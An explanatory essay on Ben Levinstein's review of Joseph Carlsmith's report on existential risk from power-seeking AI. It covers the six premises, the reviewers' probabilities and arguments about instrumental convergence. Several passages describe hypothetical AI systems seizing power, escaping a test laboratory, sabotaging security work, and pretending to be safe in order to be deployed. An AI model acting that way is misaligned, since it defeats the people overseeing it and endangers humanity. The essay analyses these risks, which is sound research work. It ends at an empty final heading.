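# Ben Levinstein's review of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

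## What was Levinstein asked to review?

The philosopher Ben Levinstein reviewed Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins most of its long-term potential. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI and is now called Coefficient Giving. He argued in six steps that AI systems could permanently take power away from people by 2070, and he put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 percent. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to comment on the argument and give their own probabilities. Levinstein's overall figure was 12 percent.

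The report came out of an Open Philanthropy project called Worldview Investigations. Carlsmith announced it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he described its conclusions as his own rough and unstable views, not the organization's position.

### The worry behind the argument

Humans control their surroundings far more than any other species does, and Carlsmith attributes much of this to mental abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. Computers need not share the brain's limits, so machines could in principle surpass people in all of these abilities. He compares building agents this capable to playing with fire.

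Carlsmith finds one popular argument for the worry suggestive but weak. It compares people to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. But chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape many aspects of the AI systems they build.

Carlsmith is concerned more specifically with AI systems that seek power. A capable agent with the wrong objectives might try, in sophisticated ways, to defeat the people who want to stop it, whereas contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to remove but does not actively resist cleanup. For that reason, he regards power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behavior to existential catastrophe. A system that does not seek power can still do a great deal of harm, but people have a better chance of noticing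 and containing it.

### Which systems the argument concerns

Carlsmith confines the argument to what he calls APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Carlsmith says a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military and business strategy, hacking and persuasion. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human thought in virtually every domain. A collection of smaller programs working together could meet it. Carlsmith set the standard low deliberately and warned that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

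Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it generates the plan in order to choose actions that serve its objectives. Strategic awareness means that the planner's model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to prevent humans from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in its planning.

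### Misalignment and the pull toward power

Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behavior that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If a designer wants a program to make money on the stock market, and the program tries to do so but misjudges a share price, it has failed through lack of competence, and Carlsmith does not call it misaligned. Misaligned behavior is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation.

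A system is PS-misaligned ("PS" for power-seeking) if there are inputs on which it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. It is practically PS-misaligned if it will actually receive such inputs. To avoid practical PS-misalignment, designers only need a system that never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it meets, which is easier than building one that would behave well in every physically possible situation.

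A system can be misaligned without being PS-misaligned. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, gave an example in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy's questionnaire for reviewers. In his example, trainers penalize an AI system for anything close to violence, and also for walking through the one fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, the system remains peaceful but uses the fire exits, because it never learned that the rule covered all of them. It has gone against its designers' wishes without trying to gain power over them.

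Carlsmith's reason for expecting misaligned systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to gain power. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes have different goals, but each will achieve more with more computing power and nothing once it is switched off. In *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023), Levinstein and Bruce Rushing state the common form of the thesis similarly: power raises an AI's chances of success whatever its goals, so people should expect it to seek power even if they do not know its goals.

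Carlsmith's argument needs a more practical version of the thesis, in which misaligned behavior by an APS system on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking on others. Garfinkel doubted this version, though he accepted the abstract one. He agreed that the best plan for the vast majority of possible objectives would include harmful grabs for power, but he did not see why training could not produce a system that rates such plans very badly. Carlsmith replied that the fire-exit case was useful, and granted that not caring enough about fire exits is much less clearly the kind of objective that gives a system reasons to seek power.

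### The six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Timelines: by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than to build ones that would be practically PS-misaligned but are at least superficially attractive to deploy.
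4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, for instance by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date in the first premise partly because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live long enough to see the claims proved right or wrong. His main arguments do not depend on the date.

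Carlsmith uses "incentives" to cover more than demand for agents themselves. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, then there are incentives in his sense to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, companies might build APS systems because current techniques make them the most efficient route to some other product, or because planning and strategic awareness emerge in sophisticated systems without anyone intending it. But he gives most weight to the usefulness of APS systems, since much of what people want from AI involves choosing actions in a complicated world to achieve a result.

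He also considers whether developers could avoid building agents by dividing the work. One program might propose plans for a company, a second predict their effect on earnings, a third predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth break them into tasks. None of the programs would pursue the company's earnings, but together they would still form an agentic planner.

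Alignment Difficulty compares two engineering tasks, and Carlsmith gives two main reasons to expect the safe version to be much harder. The first is that trainers have to reward something they can measure, and strong optimization for that measure can produce something other than what they wanted. In one of his examples, human judges rewarded an AI system that only appeared to be grasping an object. The second reason is that selecting systems that perform well by some standard does not guarantee that they care about the standard. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few men donate sperm whenever they can.

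High-Impact Failures concerns deployment, since a misaligned system does no damage until someone deploys it. The people in charge may not know that a system is misaligned, particularly if it can tell what they want to see and behaves accordingly. They may also suspect a problem and deploy the system anyway, because it is very useful or because a competitor will deploy first. The more groups that face this decision, the greater the chance that one of them gets it wrong.

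Carlsmith treats Disempowerment as a separate step because people could still correct course after a trillion-dollar disaster. He thinks they might well respond in time, but that a lasting fix would have to address the causes of the failures, such as the difficulty of alignment or the pressure to deploy. Garfinkel found it hard to picture permanent disempowerment without everyone dying. Carlsmith answered that he gave most weight to two scenarios. In one, a subset of AI systems gains a decisive advantage and takes nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in many separate ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated revolt.

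Carlsmith includes the last premise, which can look redundant, because he does not assume that humans should keep power forever. Some AI systems might have moral status, and people might one day be right to hand power to them deliberately, but his subject is disempowerment that nobody intended.

### How the premises combine

Each premise after the first is conditional, meaning that a reviewer judges it on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Writing "|" for "given", the probability of the whole is

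P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5).

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though the premises depend on one another, because each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. The product falls quickly, so a reviewer who gave every premise 80 percent would end up at about 26 percent.

A reader who expects engineers to find alignment easy should count that optimism only in the probability for the third premise. For the fifth, the same reader has to assume that alignment proved hard and that misaligned systems have already done enormous damage, then estimate how likely people would be to lose control. Multiplying the six probabilities also leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't meet all six conditions. Carlsmith said he would adjust his own figure upward to allow for other power-seeking scenarios.

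### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine and that it would share their answers with Carlsmith by default, so that he could improve the next version. It began with framing and clarity, asking reviewers to say whether the project made sense to them, summarize the key argument in their own words, and identify anything they found unclear, unreasonable or unconvincing. They could also object to the definition of an APS system.

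The form then followed the order of the report. It briefly summarized each section and either asked whether the reviewer found the reasoning persuasive or invited comments. At intervals, it also asked for a rough probability for one of the six premises. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the claims were imprecise and wanted only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship" to them, because it thought even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible". A footnote explained one way to interpret such numbers, in which someone who thinks an event is less than 10 percent likely would prefer a $10,000 bet on one face of a ten-sided die to the same bet on the event.

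Near the end of the form, reviewers saw Carlsmith's own six probabilities and were asked whether any seemed unreasonable. A separate question then asked for their overall probability of catastrophe, so they could give a figure that differed from the product of their earlier answers. Reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers in the report before starting the form. Their estimates are therefore reactions to his, and their agreement with him on a premise is weaker evidence than agreement from people who had never seen his figure.

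### The reviewer and his review

Levinstein works mainly on epistemology and decision theory, the studies of rational belief and rational choice. His *Curriculum Vitæ* lists a doctorate from Rutgers University in 2013, a year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2015, and a post at the University of Illinois from 2017. His university profile describes a growing interest in AI alignment. Open Philanthropy recommended a $58,141 grant for him to develop a course called "Computation and Humanity's Future", and another of its grants, for $80,000, supported his alignment research. Open Philanthropy therefore both requested his review and funded his work, although the grant announcements do not establish whether the money came before or after the review.

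Both men have since moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would start there in mid-November 2025 and help design Claude's character and constitution. According to *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a March 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Levinstein, by then an associate professor, had been on leave at the company and would give up his Illinois post that fall to stay.

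Carlsmith's draft dates from April 2021. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, dated his copy of the questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), 10 August of that year. On 16 December 2021 Carlsmith posted the first set of reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), with a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. He inserted replies into some of the reviews, including Garfinkel's. He added Levinstein's review to the list on 10 July 2023, but Levinstein could have written it before or after his paper with Rushing, which is dated May 2023. This account of Levinstein's views relies on that paper and Carlsmith's summary table, not on the full text of Levinstein's answers.

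## What does Levinstein think the report neglects?

In a one-sentence summary in his table of the reviews, Carlsmith says Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, the possibility that people will give AI systems power voluntarily, advantages humans might have besides intelligence, and the fact that humans are not especially power-seeking. The table does not tie these objections to particular premises, but judging by their subjects, the first three bear mainly on Disempowerment and the fourth on Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Carlsmith has discussed all four points with other people, mainly Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, who also reviewed the report.

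### Aligned against misaligned systems

By the time anyone can build a dangerous APS system, the world will probably contain many other capable AI systems, and some of them may work for people. If those systems are strong enough, misaligned ones could do a great deal of damage and still fail to take control. This objection therefore tends to lower the probability of Disempowerment, but it would raise that probability if aligned systems turned out to be weak or rare.

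Aschenbrenner made the optimistic case in his answers to Open Philanthropy. He argued that countries and companies already pursue aims that conflict with everyone else's, and that competition keeps them in check. Amazon, for example, is very powerful, yet society more or less manages to direct it. He expected a misaligned AI system to meet similar resistance from cyber-defense programs and from rival systems that people would order to fight it.

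Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can still compete. Humans constantly compete with one another and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees remain powerless. He also imagined powerful AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might be evenly matched and hold one another back, but if no human institution could compete with any of them, he would expect a future devoted to clicks.

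Carlsmith then separated two cases. In the first, humans can build PS-aligned APS systems, which keep humans competitive with the misaligned ones. Carlsmith would welcome this, but it requires alignment methods that don't make a system much weaker or more expensive than its rivals, even as the leading systems improve. In the second, humans can't build aligned APS systems but have other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good cybersecurity, control of computing hardware, or existing military strength. He considered this a temporary fix, if it worked at all, because the misaligned systems would keep getting better. He thought that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much the advantages in the second case would help.

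Alignment Difficulty means only that aligned systems are much harder to build, so it makes the first case less likely but does not rule it out. A few expensive aligned systems might exist alongside many misaligned ones. The outcome would then depend on their relative strength, which Levinstein wanted the report to examine.

Aschenbrenner also doubted that many different AI systems would all fail in the same way. Carlsmith answered that they could share a cause of failure, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He did not assume these systems would cooperate. If AI progress is fairly slow, he expects humans and misaligned systems to trade and bargain in complicated ways, and he finds that somewhat reassuring.

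### Power that people give away

If Levinstein's second point is right, the overall risk from AI is higher, but the probability that all six premises are true may be lower. The premises describe systems that seek power against their designers' intentions and cause enormous damage in the process. A system that people have put in charge may not have sought power in this way or caused such damage.

Garfinkel raised a similar problem in his answers to Open Philanthropy when he asked whether humanity would count as disempowered in the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where emulations of human brains dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that his definitions do not clearly cover a world in which the emulations gained power through mutually beneficial trade, even though most humans would not have wanted this on reflection. He called it "kind of an edge case" and said it could matter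 in practice. He also granted that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for instance by running their own successful economy and reaching space much sooner than people do. That future would not satisfy High-Impact Failures, no matter how little influence humans had.

Carlsmith drew the boundary more firmly in his 2025 essay on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem. He does not count a voluntary transfer of power as a "loss of control", as long as nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it. But he thinks such transfers make later misbehavior more dangerous. An AI system that does most of a laboratory's security work can more easily sabotage it, and systems that run the police and the army can more easily use force against people.

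He therefore places scenarios on a spectrum, according to how much power AI systems are given and how much they grab. At one end, a system being tested in a secure laboratory escapes and takes over, despite having been given almost no power. At the other, people have already handed AI systems control of companies, courts, governments and armies before any system goes rogue. Carlsmith's argument covers Levinstein's objection if the systems eventually grab more power than people gave them, but not if people give away nearly everything and no system ever disobeys. Carlsmith accepts that this last outcome could still be bad, but he thinks discussions of alignment have traditionally been too concerned with preventing it.

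In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues treat a transfer of this kind as an existential risk in its own right. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If AI replaces most human labor, money will no longer flow mainly to workers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to represent its citizens.

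This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so managers hand over authority to AI to stay competitive. Each of these decisions is voluntary, but nobody chooses the combined result. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich but lose their influence over where the economy goes. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome.

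Garfinkel asked Carlsmith about disempowerment that happens piece by piece over many years. Carlsmith was more optimistic about slow versions, because people might notice them and coordinate to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, since companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. No society has ever run without human labor, so both predictions rest on reasoning about incentives.

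*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, oversimplifies by listing Carlsmith's report among accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Carlsmith also gave weight to a scenario in which many systems gain power separately over a few years. But even that scenario involves misaligned power-seeking, unlike gradual disempowerment.

### Human advantages besides intelligence

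Levinstein and Rushing point out in their 2023 paper that an AI system could think better than any human and still begin with no body and no money. They suggest that its reliance on electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder, and that it might want humans around to trade with for physical work. Even if it could take over, it might find an easier way to get what it wanted. These considerations lower the probability of Disempowerment, and some also make it less likely that a system will try to take over.

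Aschenbrenner particularly emphasized computing hardware. He expected whoever had the most of it to be the most powerful, and armed forces can seize or destroy hardware. If a misaligned system began to take over, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could hit the system's data centers.

Carlsmith doubted this would be so easy. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's hardware. It could improve its software so that it needed less hardware, or get more by buying it, hacking into it or persuading people to provide it. Governments might not know which projects were dangerous, and might think the downsides of an attack too great even if they did.

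Aschenbrenner also argued that societies are very cautious about new technology. He cited the suspension of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects. Carlsmith agreed that this caution was helpful, but he pointed to the opposite attitude in gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities in order to study them.

Levinstein's second objection bears on how long these advantages last. Armies, factories and power stations protect humans only while humans control them, so a society that hands them over to AI systems gives up much of its protection against those systems.

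### Intelligent but not especially power-seeking

Most people can plan and understand what power could do for them, yet few devote their lives to acquiring it. If intelligence and planning do not make humans especially power-seeking, they may not have that effect on AI systems either. Harmless APS systems would then be easier to build, which would make Alignment Difficulty less likely. Fewer deployed systems would also seek power on a large scale, which would make High-Impact Failures less likely.

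Levinstein and Rushing's paper develops a related argument in much more detail. They think the case for AI risk blurs three meanings of "power".

Resource control power, the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity, is the kind of power that matters most for existential risk. These resources include other agents' decisions as well as physical goods, so the president of the United States has a great deal of this power. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, because it would not affect humanity's fate in the same way.

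Goal robust power means being well placed to achieve a fixed goal however circumstances turn out. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down. That person has more of this kind of power because they can change plans. Similarly, a chess player who controls the center is well placed against many moves the opponent might make.

Goal agnostic power depends on what an observer knows. An agent has it if someone who is unsure of its goals would still expect it to get what it wants, because its position is useful for many goals. The concept helps people forecast what an unfamiliar AI system might acquire, but the system has no reason to care about their uncertainty.

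A person can have one of these kinds of power without another. The presidency, for example, brings enormous control over resources, but it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing expect that nearly everyone would accept an easy $10 million, but that many people would avoid becoming president.

They consider goal-robust power predictable because it follows from planning for a distant goal. Any agent with such a goal will meet surprises, so it usually benefits from being ready for them. How it should prepare depends on its goal and abilities. A great mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs to stay alive and have some money, but may not want to spend years getting rich. An observer can predict that survival will be useful for almost any goal, at least until the agent has achieved it, but it is much harder to predict whether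 control over the world's resources will be.

Levinstein and Rushing's most elaborate example is an AI system whose goal is to calculate π. According to the usual argument, it would try to capture silicon production and chip factories, and might eventually turn the universe into computing hardware. They answer that this plan might be fast but fragile, since a rival superintelligence, an alien civilization or some cosmic event could ruin it. The system might do better to fill the galaxy with hardy microorganisms engineered to calculate π. Or it might benefit less from owning factories than from an economy that can keep producing and improving chips. They conclude that an AI system will seek resource control power only if a robust plan for achieving its goal requires it.

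The example is less reassuring than it seems, because a system that depends on an economy to make its chips has a reason to influence that economy. Levinstein and Rushing's definition of resource control power includes directing other agents' decisions, so a system looking for a robust plan could still end up seeking the dangerous kind of power.

Levinstein and Rushing accept that taking over would be among the best plans in some circumstances. A system might see humans, or another AI that humans could build, as a threat to its survival, or it might need large amounts of a material that humans also need. They therefore conclude that, without knowing a system's goal and how it could robustly achieve it, people should not be very confident that the system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity, or that it won't.

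Garfinkel was cautious about comparing AI systems to humans because evolution often rewarded violence, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder. Human aggression is therefore weak evidence of how AI systems will behave. He also found it reassuring that many people treat certain acts as off-limits despite this history. His example of a harmless planner was a couch potato who understands the world well enough but mostly stays home and plays video games.

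Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would probably do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He is concerned about a couch potato who also greatly outperforms humans at science, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and who might gain many kinds of power with as little effort. But he granted that excellent scientists can resemble couch potatoes in many respects, which makes it easier to imagine improving an AI system's scientific ability without making it much more power-seeking.

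He made a similar argument later, in reply to an online commenter who thought the report had ignored the downsides a misaligned AI system would weigh before attempting a takeover. He wrote that starting a billion-dollar company is not worth the effort for most people, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People usually live among others of similar ability, and laws and moral scruples restrain them further. If people hold back mainly because gaining power is hard or risky, a much more capable AI system may not do the same, but if they hold back because of what they value, training might produce similar restraint in AI.

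### How strong is the case for instrumental convergence?

In the same reply, Carlsmith conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report. The report's version of the thesis covers only what a misaligned system would do on some inputs. To show that such a system is dangerous in practice, he would need to argue about the inputs it will actually receive, and those arguments depend on the combination of its objectives, abilities and opportunities. He described the report's treatment of this point as more a catalog of challenges than a direct argument.

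The exchange was about Carlsmith's post. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Carlsmith told the commenter that he does not think there is a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from less powerful systems. Tarsney (2025), another of the report's reviewers, reached a similar view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He found some truth in instrumental convergence but thought it might not predict much, because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He found it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

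In June 2026, another reviewer went further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), which separates three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. The third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs the third claim and that its leading defenses do not establish it.

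Thorstad explains the gap with an example about himself. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This is a harder case than Carlsmith's billion-dollar check, because picking up the check harms nobody. Knowing that someone would cross the street for money therefore gives us little evidence about whether they would disempower everyone else to get it.

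Thorstad first considers the argument that developers will deploy misaligned systems that seek catastrophic amounts of power. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such failures fall far short of the misalignment the argument requires, and that many depend on very simple systems.

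He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because a system can give the right answer without being disposed to act on it. Carlsmith had told Garfinkel that he worried about training that rewards a system for behaving well while it plans to gain power later.

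Thorstad then turns to a mathematical defense by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward, and define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total value of the best course of action starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because power should concern only the future. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, so this measure is close to what Levinstein and Rushing call goal agnostic power. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. Of the ways to reshuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favor the state with more options as favor the one with fewer. An agent that has been shut down stays in a single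 state forever, so most arrangements favor avoiding shutdown.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about keeping options open. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also keep its options open, so the theorem does not show that agents will want to disempower humanity.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, the same theorem favors going there. If real agents would go, designers can easily make them harmless. But if a clever agent would see that these states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior.

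Levinstein's last objection is that the number of possible reward arrangements does not show how likely training is to produce them. Suppose someone gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the values would describe a robber, but that does not mean this person could easily have become one.

Thorstad's objections don't rule out that AI systems will seek power, and Carlsmith's argument may not need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. High-Impact Failures requires that deployed systems together do great damage through misaligned power-seeking, and Disempowerment also allows for the combined effects of many systems. Humanity could lose control even if no single system sought enough power to cause this alone.

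## How does he arrive at about 12%?

Levinstein was more confident than Carlsmith in four of the six premises and less confident in the other two. The table gives both men's probabilities. Each running total is the chance that the premise in that row and every premise above it are true.

| Premise | Levinstein | Running total | Carlsmith | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 75% | 65% | 65% |
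| Incentives | 65% | 48.8% | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 31.7% | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 80% | 25.4% | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 12.7% | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 11.4% | 95% | 5.1% |

Levinstein estimated a 75 percent chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070 and, if so, a 65 percent chance of strong incentives to build them. The chance of both is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 49 percent. Multiplying by 65 percent for Alignment Difficulty leaves 32 percent, and then by 80 percent for High-Impact Failures leaves 25 percent. Multiplying by 50 percent for Disempowerment and 90 percent for Catastrophe leaves 11.4 percent.

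His stated overall figure was 12 percent. Reviewers gave that figure separately, so it did not have to match the product. He may have rounded up, or he may have allowed for catastrophes that don't meet all six conditions. Carlsmith said he would add "a percentage point or two" to his own 5 percent for that reason. We can't infer much from such a small gap, since raising Levinstein's Disempowerment estimate from 50 to 55 percent would have brought his product to 12.5 percent.

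Carlsmith also tested how much his result depended on his choices by entering low and high estimates for the premises, which gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Levinstein's 12 percent is well within the wider range, so the difference between their totals is weak evidence by itself of a serious disagreement.

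### Where the two estimates differ

Levinstein's product is about 2.2 times Carlsmith's. Dividing one man's probability by the other's, premise by premise, shows where the factor comes from:

(75/65) × (65/80) × (65/40) × (80/65) × (50/40) × (90/95) ≈ 1.15 × 0.81 × 1.63 × 1.23 × 1.25 × 0.95 ≈ 2.2.

Levinstein's and Carlsmith's differences on the first two premises nearly cancel. Levinstein was more optimistic about the technology but less sure that anyone would have strong reasons to build it, so his combined probability for the two premises was 49 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 52 percent. They differ most on Alignment Difficulty. If Levinstein had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise and kept his other figures, his final probability would have been 7 percent rather than about 12 percent.

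Carlsmith gave reasons for each of his probabilities, and a reader has to dispute those reasons to reach Levinstein's. His 65 percent for Timelines was a personal forecast that drew on other research at Open Philanthropy. In one of those studies, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated trends in machine learning, using the human brain as a reference point, and estimated that the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 was above 65 percent.

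Carlsmith had some doubt about Incentives because agentic planning and strategic awareness might not turn out to be very useful. People often assume that an AI system will need the same abilities a human uses for a task, and he thought such predictions had a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that someone might have expected driving to require. Levinstein's 65 percent allows for a greater chance than Carlsmith's 80 percent that planning and strategic awareness won't be very useful.

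Carlsmith gave Alignment Difficulty 40 percent because the premise sets a modest standard, covering only the inputs a system will actually receive. He thought strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a great deal in meeting it. A system might pretend to be safe so that people would deploy it, but he considered this a fairly specific behavior, because the system would have to care about deployment and fool developers who were looking for deception. A reader who puts the premise at 65 percent has to trust training, testing or the caution of developers less than he did.

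The next two premises together raise Levinstein's figure by another factor of 1.5. Carlsmith thought large failures were likely once there were misaligned systems that people were tempted to use. He went no higher than 65 percent partly because he expected earlier, smaller accidents to serve as warnings. He also noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

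Catastrophe is the only later premise on which Levinstein was less confident than Carlsmith, giving it 90 percent rather than 95. It could be false if the AI systems that took power went on to create a good future, perhaps because intelligent agents tend to converge on similar values. Carlsmith was skeptical of that idea but admitted he had not thought very much about the premise. Levinstein's lower figure reduces the product of the probabilities by only about a twentieth.

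### Objections that seem to point the other way

Levinstein's estimate is more than twice Carlsmith's, which is odd because most of his objections make the argument look weaker. He wanted more attention to aligned AI systems and to human advantages besides intelligence, both of which make Disempowerment less likely, yet he rated that premise 10 points higher than Carlsmith did. He also observed that humans are not especially power-seeking, which counts against Alignment Difficulty, yet he rated that premise 25 points higher.

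These views are consistent, because a reviewer can think that a report neglects a topic without thinking that the topic would change the answer much. Levinstein may also have already taken these considerations into account, in which case his figures would have been higher without them. Carlsmith's lower figures already reflect several reasons for optimism, such as testing before deployment, regulation and the fear of liability, so Levinstein could think that Carlsmith left out some good reasons for optimism and relied too heavily on others.

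His objection about power that people give away is different because it describes a danger mostly outside the six premises. That could explain why his overall estimate is higher than the product, but the difference is only 0.6 percentage points. If he counted voluntary transfers as a separate route to catastrophe, he gave them very little weight.

### Carlsmith's revised estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises. When Carlsmith added Levinstein's review to the public list in July 2023, his estimate was therefore much closer to Levinstein's 12 percent than his original 5 percent had been.

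In a 2023 essay on how people should revise their beliefs about AI risk, Carlsmith wrote that he realized soon after releasing the report that 5 percent was too low. Because he had put Timelines at 65 percent, a total of 5 percent implied only about an 8 percent risk if APS systems arrived. He expected to be much more frightened than that if he saw machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion.

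Carlsmith had come close to Levinstein's estimate of the risk once APS systems are feasible. If he kept Timelines at 65 percent, dividing his total of more than 10 percent by that figure gives a risk above 15 percent. Levinstein's premises imply 15.2 percent.

Fear can mislead people when danger seems close, as when a nervous passenger becomes convinced mid-flight that the plane will crash. Carlsmith considered this problem but decided to trust his future self anyway, because he would have much more evidence by then. His argument gives people a good reason to check whether their estimates are consistent. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is high, since someone who expected to feel calm in front of such machines could use it to defend a low estimate.

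### The 25 percent estimate

In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Levinstein and Rushing wrote that they saw a "moderate probability" that an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) system, one that surpasses humans in cognitive ability, would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat to humanity. Their personal estimate was 25 percent.

This is about double Levinstein's 12 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Two people gave the later one, which has no deadline and concerns what an advanced AGI would do once it exists. The 12 percent allows for the possibility that nobody can build APS systems by 2070 or has much reason to. Removing those two doubts from Levinstein's estimate raises it to 23 percent, which is close to 25.

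Even this comparison is loose, so the 25 percent does not show whether Levinstein became more worried. An AGI that surpasses humans must meet a higher standard than an APS system. The footnote also concerns a system that pursues power in a threatening way, and humanity might survive the threat.

The paper suggests more confidence about incentives than the review does. Levinstein and Rushing thought it "quite unlikely" that people would end up with only AGIs that have no goals, because firms face considerable economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals well. Levinstein's review gave a 35 percent chance that there would not be strong incentives to build APS systems. The two claims differ somewhat, because an APS system also needs strategic awareness. If he had put Incentives at 90 percent and kept his other estimates the same, his product would have been about 16 percent.

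### If the first two premises come true

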